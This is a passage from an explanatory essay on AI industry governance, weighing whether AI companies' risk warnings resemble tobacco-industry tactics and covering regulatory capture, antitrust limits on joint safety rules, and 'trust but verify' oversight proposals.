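Tobacco companies spent decades denying a danger that their own researchers had found. Leading AI companies, by contrast, warn the public that their products might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose existential risks. If the reason to distrust tobacco companies is that they lied, comparing AI developers to them seems unfair.

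Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, sees the warnings as a different strategy with the same purpose. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction distracts politicians from existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggests that only the companies understand the technology well enough to control it. Kayser-Bril points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning. Elon Musk and the other executives who called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 did not pause their own work.

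Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a related accusation, "doom marketing", or advertising a product as so powerful that it is frightening. The timing of AI companies' warnings can look convenient. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares.

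There is good evidence that the warnings are not only a strategy. Many academics with nothing to sell have given the same warnings, some of them before the companies existed. The warnings also brought more regulation in Europe, where legislators added duties for the most capable models to the AI Act. They expose the companies to political risk as well. Anthropic told investors in its share filing that its views on safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The filing is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

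A sincere warning can still benefit the company that gives it. Executives may believe that AI is dangerous and also notice that saying so attracts talented staff and makes their models sound impressive. The closer parallel with tobacco may be the low-tar cigarette, which reassured worried smokers and kept them buying. In its complaint about "safety branding", the coalition similarly accuses Anthropic of persuading people that it can be trusted to handle the danger, rather than of hiding the danger.

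Technology companies still use the older method of disputing the evidence when accused of harm that has already happened. Kayser-Bril notes that in an early 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive by design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products.

### Influence over the rules

Sincere companies can also bend regulation towards their own interests. Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that regulated firms often shape rules subtly, and that this doesn't require corruption. Officials who need advice about frontier models have to ask the people who build them, and those people see the problems from the company's side. Frontier AI also has the three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) associates with the highest risk of regulatory capture: technology that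 changes quickly, companies that know much more than regulators, and a few firms that control most of the resources.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure the problem. They compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories, from earlier research and media reports. They then read 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch.

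Journalists report many kinds of industry influence, at about two and a half instances per article, but the count does not measure how often that influence changed a law. News coverage favours conflict, and without a similar count for banks or drug companies, nobody can tell whether AI is unusual. The list is also broad enough to include breaking copyright law, which is wrong but does not necessarily mean that a company has captured the people who enforce it.

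The most common arguments in the study are against regulation, but critics such as David Sacks accuse Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would burden its competitors. Some companies may be doing one and some the other, and a company can support a rule in public while working to soften its details. Officials therefore learn more from which provisions a company tries to change, and who would benefit, than from whether it says it wants regulation.

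### Competition law and joint safety rules

An AI version of INPO would face a legal problem that nuclear operators largely avoided. American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and AI companies are direct competitors. If they agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers could complain that the companies had conspired to withhold a better product.

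A good motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

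Courts have reason to be suspicious of joint safety rules. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after officials connected to a boiler-parts manufacturer used the society's safety code to suggest that a competitor's new device was dangerous. A body run by the leading AI developers could do the same to a start-up by declaring its cheaper model unsafe.

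Companies can usually share information about security flaws or help write tests that anyone may use, as long as each decides for itself what to sell. Agreements to pause, to refuse certain customers or to punish a member are much harder to defend under antitrust law, yet self-regulation needs those sanctions. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. Congress could also grant an exemption or impose the rule itself. Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid the antitrust problem if legislation required it, because each company would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

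### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to regulate AI companies without first deciding whether they are honest, an approach it summarises as "trust but verify". Governor Newsom had asked three scholars to lead the study of frontier AI after he vetoed SB 1047. The report draws lessons from consumer products and the energy industry, including the harm done when companies keep safety evidence to themselves, but does not allege that AI developers share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

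The group recommended using the industry's expertise and checking its claims independently. Companies would publish more about their testing and security. Outside researchers who look for flaws and employees who report dangers would get legal protection. Developers would report harmful incidents after release, so that officials could see where the tests had failed. Several of these ideas appear in SB 53.

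It makes sense to leave motives aside, because a sincere company can misjudge its own model and a cynical one may behave well if it expects violations to be caught. Verification also helps honest companies, which cannot otherwise prove that they are more careful than a rival with better advertising. But verification works only if someone acts on the results. Responsible Care eventually added outside auditors, while Peach Bottom's managers changed after the NRC closed their plant. The California group did not endorse any particular law or say who should be able to stop a developer that fails an inspection.

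Ball suggests that the government authorise private organisations to set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do. The private organisations might keep up with the technology better than officials can, and they would not belong to the companies they inspect. Developers would still be tempted to choose the most lenient organisation, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw an organisation's authority.
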